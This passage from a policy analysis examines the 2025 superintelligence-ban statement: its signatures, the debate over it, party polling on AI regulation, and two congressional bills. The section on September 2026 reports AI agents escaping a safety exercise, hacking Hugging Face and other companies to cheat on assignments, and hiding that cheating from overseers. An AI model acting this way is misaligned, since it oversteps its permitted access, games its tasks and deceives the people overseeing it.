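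Mainstream outlets focused on the unlikely mix of signatories. CBS News ran the Associated Press report as *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described public figures "across the ideological spectrum". O'Brien also cautioned that AI companies sometimes exaggerate what their products can do and that talk of superintelligence may help to sell them. Tegmark agreed that there was plenty of hype but replied that AI had still advanced much faster in four years than most people had predicted. Transformer disclosed that the institute was a donor to its publisher, so some of the specialist coverage was not entirely independent.

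News outlets choose stories partly because they are surprising, and it is surprising for Prince Harry and Steve Bannon to agree on any subject. Friendly coverage of their agreement is evidence that conservative editors saw no party line to defend in October 2025, but not that they had examined the policy.

### How many people signed

Published totals range from about 700 to more than 136,000. They look contradictory but mostly come from different dates.

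| Date | Signatures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 October 2025, at launch | More than 700 | TIME |
| 22 October, morning | More than 1,000 | Nolan |
| 22 October, evening | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Within days | More than 29,000 | TPUSA |
| Within days | 32,214 | TheZvi |
| About the end of October | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Undated copy of the statement's website | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute |
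| June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute |

The earliest figures cover people who signed before or around the launch, and the later ones include members of the public who signed online. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures in its newsletter, between Mowshowitz's count and the institute's. The undated figure of 71,390 falls between the October and June counts, so it probably dates from between those months. A campaign leaflet gives a total of over 136,000, slightly more than the June count, so it may have been printed a little later. The institute's newsletter gives "over 65,000" signatures in its headline but "almost 65,000" in its text.

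The total of 71,390 signatures includes 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by Ekō, an online campaigning group. When the user plex shared the Future of Life Institute's statement on an online forum on launch day, plex thought that Ekō's version checked people less strictly. The institute verifies the signatures it publishes by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review them. For some signers, it also makes direct contact or finds a public declaration. The 5,000 are about 7% of the total, so excluding them all would not change it much.

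Nearly half of the signatures recorded by June 2026 arrived in roughly the first ten days, when the celebrities were in the news. Within days, the statement also passed the roughly 31,000 signatures of the 2023 pause letter. But people anywhere in the world could sign, and the institute does not break down its totals by party or country, so they cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats signed in similar numbers.

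### Ball and Krishnan: who would be allowed to build it?

Ball made the best-known criticism, calling the statement counterproductive and silly. He asked how anyone could show that superintelligence was safe without building it first. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes the core of his answer, which he developed in the debate with Tegmark.

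Ball argued that scientists cannot reach a consensus by speculation, so somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence and test them in a confined setting. The ban would forbid this, so governments would have to exempt a "sanctioned venue and institution". The ban would also have to be global, because otherwise some country would build superintelligence as soon as it could. In his view, a consortium of governments, which already have armies and police, would end up with sole control over the most powerful technology ever made. Ball thought this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence" and added that a policy spelled out in this way would not feel nice to sign.

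Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, endorsed Ball's argument. Mowshowitz read both men as offering a choice between building superintelligence as soon as possible and creating a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power". Krishnan's support mattered because he worked for Trump, whereas Ball had left the administration. But his post was not an instruction to the party, and Turning Point's report suggests that other conservatives did not treat it as one.

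Ball's second objection concerned definitions. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, advanced many sciences, was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and meaningfully sped up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous, but he argued that a statute broad enough to stop superintelligence might well ban it. He predicted that in practice lawmakers would permit something like GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because it sounded too frightening.

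### The replies: agree on the aim first

The blogger Scott Alexander defended statements of intent that come without a plan. He argued that they let people discover that others care about a problem, and that specific plans can follow. He compared the statement to calls for the abolition of slavery, questioned Ball's assumptions about how a ban would work, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing.

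Ball accepted that the comparison made some sense. He said he objected to a ban "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would continue under it, and that he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement. Kokotajlo supposed that the drafters had added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. He considered the statement basically common sense and agreed that it was not a detailed policy.

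Tegmark drew a comparison with child labour, arguing that reformers were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour" in law. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice and that he and Tegmark disagreed about what superintelligence is. He preferred incremental improvements. In their later debate, Tegmark called the statement's vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He used child pornography as another example, saying that broad agreement that it should be illegal gave experts a reason to settle the age limits and definitions.

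Another participant, Simeon, denied that safety requires a government monopoly. Countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating a monopoly, and Simeon thought developers could prove safety before building. Tegmark made a similar argument, using nuclear power as an example. Before a company gets permission to start building a reactor, it has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and it can choose any design that meets that standard.

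Ball thought regulation of this kind worked differently. The US aviation regulator checks that turbines and other parts meet technical standards, which engineers developed through long experience, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write comparable standards for a system as general as an advanced AI before people had used it. Mowshowitz, who sided with Tegmark, also doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the realistic goal was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

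### Where each argument holds

ControlAI's detailed plan for a ban comes fairly close to what Ball predicted, because it includes GUARD, an official international laboratory for advanced research. MIRI's draft plan has no such laboratory. Its US-Chinese council would stop other people's training runs but would not be responsible for building superintelligence.

Ball was right that an effective ban needs enforcement across borders and that this would give governments considerable new powers, but he was wrong to treat an official builder of superintelligence as unavoidable. The statement's first condition for lifting the prohibition is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably. The statement does not promise that scientists will reach that consensus, and governments could leave the prohibition in place if scientists never do. Ball's word "unchecked"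 is also too strong for MIRI's design, in which the United States and China would each hold a veto, although a veto would do little to protect the citizens of other countries.

The objection is harder to answer for signers who want superintelligence eventually, as Bengio's comment about advancing "safely toward" it suggests he does. They need evidence that it can be built safely. Smaller systems and better theory might supply some of it, but if the remaining dangers appear only in a system near the forbidden level, somebody would have to be allowed to build one, and the statement does not specify who.

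The answer to Alexander's question, why a government monopoly would be worse than doing nothing, depends mostly on how likely one thinks disaster is. Asked in the debate for the probability that AI would take over the world and kill large numbers of people, Ball said about 0.01%. The Cognitive Revolution's host reported that Ball later said he had made the number up on the spot because he did not take the concept seriously. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if superintelligence arrived with no regulation, an estimate that makes the race the greater danger. Ball feared tyranny, in which a small group controls the machines and most people have little power. He thought licensing would make this likelier, so on his estimates a monopoly is more dangerous than the race.

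When Tegmark asked whom a company would compensate if everyone were extinct, Ball conceded that lawsuits are no help in that case and that extreme risks are a classic reason for other kinds of policy. But he did not think anyone had yet produced persuasive evidence that AI posed a risk of extinction.

Alexander and Tegmark were right that people can agree on an aim before they design the law. Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, later helped turn its aim into a policy that other signers might reject. In July 2026 his organisation, the AI Futures Project, proposed slowing AI research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, as reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). The statement had called for a prohibition that lasts until scientists and the public agree, not until a target year.

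The comparison with child labour also has a weakness, because reformers were arguing over the minimum age for work that children already did in mines and factories. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so legislators would have to write a ban that covers less capable systems, including some that people want. The host of The Cognitive Revolution was glad to have signed the petition but agreed with Ball that turning it into effective policy would not be easy, and that a ban in one country alone carried competitive risks.

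Ball suspected that many of the statement's signers had vaguer worries than Tegmark's, and that a regulator set up to satisfy them all would consider more than extinction. If it had to consider jobs too, then unions and established businesses could press it to block a harmless and useful model. Ball said he would not support a law under which the Supreme Court simply voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry much about the results. He expected a board of interest groups to be far more restrictive.

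Tegmark agreed that the signers had many different reasons. He said he would be happy to start with one very light rule requiring a company, before launching a system, to make a good quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government. That rule would directly address Mullen's concern, but not the handouts Bannon feared or the advertising Gordon-Levitt disliked.

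## What voters of each party told pollsters

A poll that the Future of Life Institute released at the same time as the October 2025 statement is better evidence of what ordinary Americans thought than the statement's signatures. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64% of 2,000 US adults thought superhuman AI should wait until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or should never exist. In the same poll, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% backed the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

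### Where the 64% comes from

Bryson Gillette Insights, a research firm, surveyed 2,000 adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It reached them by text message and through a panel, and weighted the answers to match the national population. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the slides for the survey, gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

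Before asking about superhuman AI, the pollsters defined it as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents also read that supporters expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The poll defined expert-level AI as systems as good as skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. The description is reasonably balanced, though it probably made the subject seem more urgent to respondents.

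The 64% combines two answers reported by Transformer: 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% would allow it once it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% would let development go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The pollsters classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

The 5% counts only people who chose "as quickly as possible". When the institute launched the statement, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as quoted by Hardin. That 95% includes people who were undecided and about 11% who were happy to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. That fairly describes how companies were developing AI in 2025, so support for the status quo was probably closer to 16% than 5%.

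The 73% also needs careful interpretation because respondents rated each approach to AI development separately, and some supported approaches that contradict each other. Among people who worked in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development.

The slides do not break down the 64% by party, but they include related results. Heavily regulated development was the most popular option among both Democrats and Republicans. The 64% were ideologically similar to adults overall. The group that would let superhuman AI go ahead leaned Republican, at 47%, but it was so small that its Republicans made up less than 8% of all adults. Views differed more clearly by knowledge of AI than by party. Among those who did best on a quiz about what AI could already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with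 49% of those who did worst.

### Democrats and Republicans compared

Two later polls asked about something close to a superintelligence ban and published results by party. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Large majorities of both parties agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. AIPI is not a neutral pollster; in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, it describes its mission as educating people about the "urgent need" for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence.

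Data for Progress, a progressive firm, conducted the other poll in September 2026. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the proposal, including majorities of both parties, and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams did not report whether the question named Sanders, and naming him might have put off some Republicans. The question also combined the pause with the ban, so the results don't show how much support each had on its own.

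Pollsters with less at stake have mostly asked about AI regulation in general. In 2025, Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, to ask whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) collected Gallup's results in a memo, along with a September 2024 YouGov poll in which 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Vanderbilt University asked whether people favoured regulating AI at all (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). In May 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

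Three more surveys measured attitudes to AI or to the government's record on it. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) is based on a survey of 5,023 adults, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) on one of 1,330. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarises an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults.

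| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | June 2026 | 84% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| Pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence | September 2026 | 72% | 63% | Common Dreams |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | September 2025 | 88% | 79% | Public Citizen |
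| Favour regulating AI | March 2026 | 56% | 61% | Axios |
| Put the public interest before innovation | May 2026 | 83% | 77% | Balara |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | Labow |

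On every question, more than half of Democrats and at least half of Republicans gave the cautious answer, but the gap between the parties varied a good deal. In early 2026 Republicans were five points more likely than Democrats to favour regulating AI, but 24 points less likely to think the government had done too little. Respondents could treat the second question as one about the Trump administration, which Democrats were always likely to judge more harshly.

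A party gap also seems to be opening in how people feel about AI. Pew found that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it in 2023, but the parties were level by June 2025. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too fast. The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not form a single trend, but Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats having come to see AI more positively over the past year. The Republican majority of 54% in the AP-NORC poll is thin. The margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample and must be wider for Republicans alone, so the true figure could be about half.

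### The gap on AI and the gap on immigration

The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better, a gap of 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In each party, 22% thought the two would have handled AI about the same, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

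AI was the least polarised of the eight issues, but only by about ten points when the question named two party leaders. The same respondents were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. The questions differ in more than the names, so this isn't an experiment, and people can think their own side more competent without wanting different laws. Still, the results suggest that voters who agree about AI would readily divide by party if AI became a contest between politicians.

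The parties did split on one policy question, whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. ControlAI and MIRI both concluded that a ban would eventually need an international agreement, so they can't easily drop the part of their plans that is least popular among Republicans.

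The partisan split may depend on what the agreement covers. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults from online panels for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The survey found that a bipartisan majority favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Some Republicans who dislike coordination in general apparently accept a treaty against a particular danger.

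The parties also differed in whom they trusted. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, concluded that AI was not a polarised issue but found that the parties differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. Voters who distrust scientists may not accept the scientific consensus that the October 2025 statement requires.

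### How the wording moves the answer

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters two questions about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Majorities in both parties preferred standards, at 64% in one and 69% in the other. The institute concluded that voters were objecting to unregulated AI more than calling for a ban.

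Neither figure measures support for a superintelligence ban very well. A halt to everything more powerful than the models of June 2026 is a pause. The standards in the other option also had to prevent AI from evading human control, so someone worried about superintelligence could sensibly prefer them. But the 42-point drop should make campaigners cautious about any poll in which the only alternative to a ban is doing nothing. AIPI found a similar effect with local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules instead of one without.

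Poll results also vary widely with how a question mentions China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China". Three months later, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead. 43% said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33% said strict regulation was, and 23% were not sure.

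The lead was about 60 points on the first question but ten on the second. That question presented China's lead as a downside of regulation, used the less appealing word "strict" instead of "careful," and let people say they were unsure. Different pollsters asked the two questions in different months, so it is impossible to tell how much each change mattered. Still, 48% of Republicans considered limited regulation the bigger risk, compared with 42% of Democrats.

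The argument from competition did much worse when it was set against American jobs. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI or helping American companies outcompete the world. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 58% chose the workers, even if that limited companies' profits, and 20% chose competition, even if it eliminated jobs. Trump voters also chose the workers, by 50% to 24%. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

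Medicine is the best argument against a ban. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, even though 57% of the same sample wanted such systems delayed until safe or never built. In the Annenberg survey, only 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, but 57% expected it to be good for medical research. None of these polls included a question about whether people would still want a ban if it delayed a cure for cancer, though opponents would surely frame the issue that way.

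Offering "not sure" as an answer can lower a headline figure without changing the balance of opinion. In a Blue Rose poll that offered it, 57% said AI was advancing too fast and 15% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises "too fast" to 67%, close to the 64% in the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone chose an answer.

Small changes to the question can matter more. In the same Blue Rose report, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about the "future development" of AI, but 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about its long-term impact on society. Answers about extinction show a similar pattern. According to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 56% of Americans worried in April 2025 that AI would threaten the future of humanity. A month earlier, 37% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race, a figure the Future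 of Life Institute quoted beside its own results.

### Do party labels and endorsements change minds?

Researchers can test the forecast that voters would follow their leaders by giving randomly chosen groups the same proposal with different leaders' names attached and comparing the answers. None of the experiments described here did this with a superintelligence ban.

The closest poll that measured the effect of an endorsement was about taxes. Politico and the polling firm Public First varied who endorsed a bill, and Particle's *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarised the results. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. His endorsement had more effect than those of other Republican lawmakers, by some measures more than twice as much. Democratic endorsements hardly moved his supporters.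 In an example of negative polarization, his opponents would give up roughly $33 a month in savings to resist a policy he backed.

People know what they pay in tax and dislike paying more, so an endorsement that can overcome this might change opinion even more on an unfamiliar subject. But voters may defer to Trump on taxes because the parties have fought over them for decades. The experiment doesn't show whether an endorsement would have more or less effect on opinion about AI.

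In the registered experiment *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026, participants reflected on one part of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divided $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. They also gave their views on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The experiment could show whether people judge AI differently depending on which part of their identity they have in mind, but it does not test how they respond to an endorsement or a ban.

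In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, mostly in Republican states, on statements about AI without telling them who had made each one. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against blocking state AI laws. Among voters nationally, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Only 35% agreed with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that America should clear away red tape to help its companies win. Because the names were hidden, the results don't show how Republicans would have answered had they known that Sacks was speaking for Trump.

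The fight over state AI laws is a rough real-world test of whether Trump's position sways Republican voters. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 50% of Republican voters opposed the 2025 plan to block such laws and 31% supported it, though Common Sense Media had campaigned against the plan. In June 2026, six months after Trump's order against state regulation, only 20% of Republicans in AIPI's survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Either Trump's position had not persuaded most Republicans or they had not heard about it. The second is quite likely, and would mean that his influence on their views had not yet been tested.

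PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people's party tended to predict their views on regulating technology. The policies it discusses include retraining and financial help for displaced workers, which have more in common with older arguments about the welfare state than with a ban on superintelligence.

*How new issues become polarized*, a study that surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states, also lists the choice of policy tools as one of four possible triggers of polarization. The others include competing definitions of the problem and which interest groups take part. This fits the Fox News result on international coordination, where voters who broadly agreed that AI needed rules disagreed about how to make them.

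### What voters ranked above AI

In January 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year. The cost of living was a much more immediate problem for most people. Only a quarter of those Blue Rose surveyed in December felt confident about their financial future.

In July, AI still ranked below voters' top concerns. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) asked 1,100 likely voters for their top issue. Threats to democracy came first with 28%, followed by the economy with 27%, immigration with 16% and health care with 13%. All other issues together accounted for about 16%.

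The ranking of voters' concerns changed little with the midterm elections of 3 November. The day before, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that an AP-NORC survey had put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

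Voters could still consider AI urgent without ranking it first. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but the question did not require them to rank AI against issues such as grocery prices. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) nevertheless described AI as a growing concern for Republicans before the midterms, and 74% of voters in AIPI's survey expected it to become a more important political issue.

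Data centres were the AI issue that did reach election campaigns, and a candidate could win votes on it without mentioning superintelligence. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported in October that data centres were prominent in major races. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, interviewed a Virginia Republican who thought data centres helped the country compete but worried about how much electricity they used. The same report found that the share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact had risen from 41% to 53% in a year, and that Democrats accounted for most of the increase.

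Neither party had won much public trust on AI by September 2026. In that month's AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

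## Two bills in Congress, one bipartisan and one not

Most Democratic and Republican voters told pollsters that they would support something close to a superintelligence ban, but they didn't have to commit to anything by saying so. A member of Congress who sponsors a bill takes responsibility for particular powers, penalties and agencies, and opponents can bring up any of them at the next election. Two bills show how much cross-party support remained when legislators had to take that risk. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI. A year later Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed an actual ban, but no Republican sponsored it.

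### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme

S. 2938, the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a programme for testing advanced AI systems. It covers any system that takes more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the level at which ControlAI would require a licence. The secretary could propose a new definition, for example to include smaller systems, but Congress would have to approve it.

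Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over any materials the secretary requested. The bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a large training run as a developer, so these duties would begin early. A company that refused would owe at least $1 million a day, even if it had released nothing. It also could not give outsiders access to the system, for example by publishing it as open source.

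The tests would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include an AI escaping human control, deceiving its operators or threatening critical infrastructure, and a foreign adversary turning an AI into a weapon. They also include serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. The list covers most of the concerns that signers of the October 2025 statement raised a few weeks later.

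After the tests, the developer would receive a formal report on the risks, but a bad report would not prevent release. The bill prohibits deployment only for developers that fail to cooperate, so it does not grant the power that Dean Ball calls "a federally mandated veto point." Ball's worry still has some basis, because the bill does not define what counts as taking part, and officials who disliked a model could keep asking for more material. In its *Review* (2025), the blog Chemical Facility Security News says that the bill does not let the energy department regulate developers, but that the reporting duty and the fine amount to a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly turn into an active one. The blog also notes that the bill provides no new money.

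The bill defines a system as superintelligence if it has all three of the following characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. The system can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and it may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The usual definition sets a much higher bar than matching people at most tasks.

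Officials running the programme would help Congress judge whether AI was approaching that point. If superintelligence seemed likely, they would draw up options for "preventing or managing" it, including nationalization. Within 360 days the secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering licensing, the monitoring of AI hardware and the possible need for a new agency. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

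Hawley had therefore sponsored a bill, S. 2938, that treats superintelligence as a real possibility and preventing it as a legitimate aim of government. But Congress would have to pass another law to prevent it, and a senator who opposed a ban could still vote for S. 2938 solely to see the test results.

### The warnings of September 2026

The bill did not advance for almost a year. By then AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had begun to cause trouble outside the companies that ran them. The public learned in July 2026 that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking instructions.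 OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. By early September Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their systems had hacked other companies.

Around the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described how members of Congress responded. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on S. 2938, arguing that swarms of hacking agents had removed any remaining doubt about the danger. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.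 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, promoted their Frontier Act, a comprehensive AI bill.

A more modest bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct a federal agency to publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 3 September. Common Dreams pointed out that companies could ignore the guidelines.

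Senators from both parties were also negotiating a larger bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce it the following week. The negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Both provisions would go further than S. 2938. The draft would also override state AI laws. The Senate had rejected a similar idea by 99 votes to 1 the year before, but this time federal rules would replace the state laws.

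On 16 September, Everett and Gold wrote that the chance to act on AI safety before the November midterm elections had essentially gone (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026). By 29 September the negotiations had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The House was leaving for a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that it would do nothing on AI first. In the Senate, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). A single senator can stop a bill that its sponsor tries to pass by unanimous consent, so one objection is weak evidence of the party's view.

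Solender noted that crises had led to major bipartisan laws before, such as the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Congress had many months to work on those laws, but in September 2026 it had a few weeks before an election.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and published it on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and a system that met either would be illegal. The first covers systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for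 instance by overthrowing the US government.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill contains some of the same wording, but it also requires that the system be autonomous and have the potential to modify itself. Without those conditions, the ban would cover AGI and perhaps some existing systems, because "a broad range" has no obvious lower limit. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which describes the full text, gives a stricter version in which the system has to outperform people in most domains. The definition based on disempowerment resembles the one in MIRI's treaty and would be just as hard to test safely.

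The bill also restricts precursor capabilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Casar described this as a ban on systems that show these characteristics. The summary is milder and has officials supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Either version could affect AI companies immediately, because the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had tried to hide their cheating, which looks a lot like deceiving humans.

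A separate pause would start at once for systems that take 10^25 operations or more to train. It would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release.

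The two bills would treat a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP very differently. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not require testing of the resulting model, because it falls below the bill's threshold. Sanders and Casar's bill would make the developer wait until the department opened and then obtain a charter. ControlAI's proposal would also require a licence for the run, and MIRI's would forbid it.

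Nobody could predict how long the pause would last. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, and the pause would continue until a later president filled them. An administration opposed to AI regulation could therefore prolong the country's strictest AI rule by not making appointments.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face legal dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls against superintelligence.

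Sanders and Casar combined a ban on superintelligence with a pause, licensing and safety reviews in one bill, so a member of Congress who wanted only the ban would have had to support the rest too.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September, between the bill's announcement and its publication, Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, and several hundred people came, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Bannon had signed the institute's statement the year before.

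Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". He blamed both parties for Congress's inaction and warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. He also called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing", which is unlikely to have helped him win over Republicans. He wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and he challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs that target candidates who favour strict rules.

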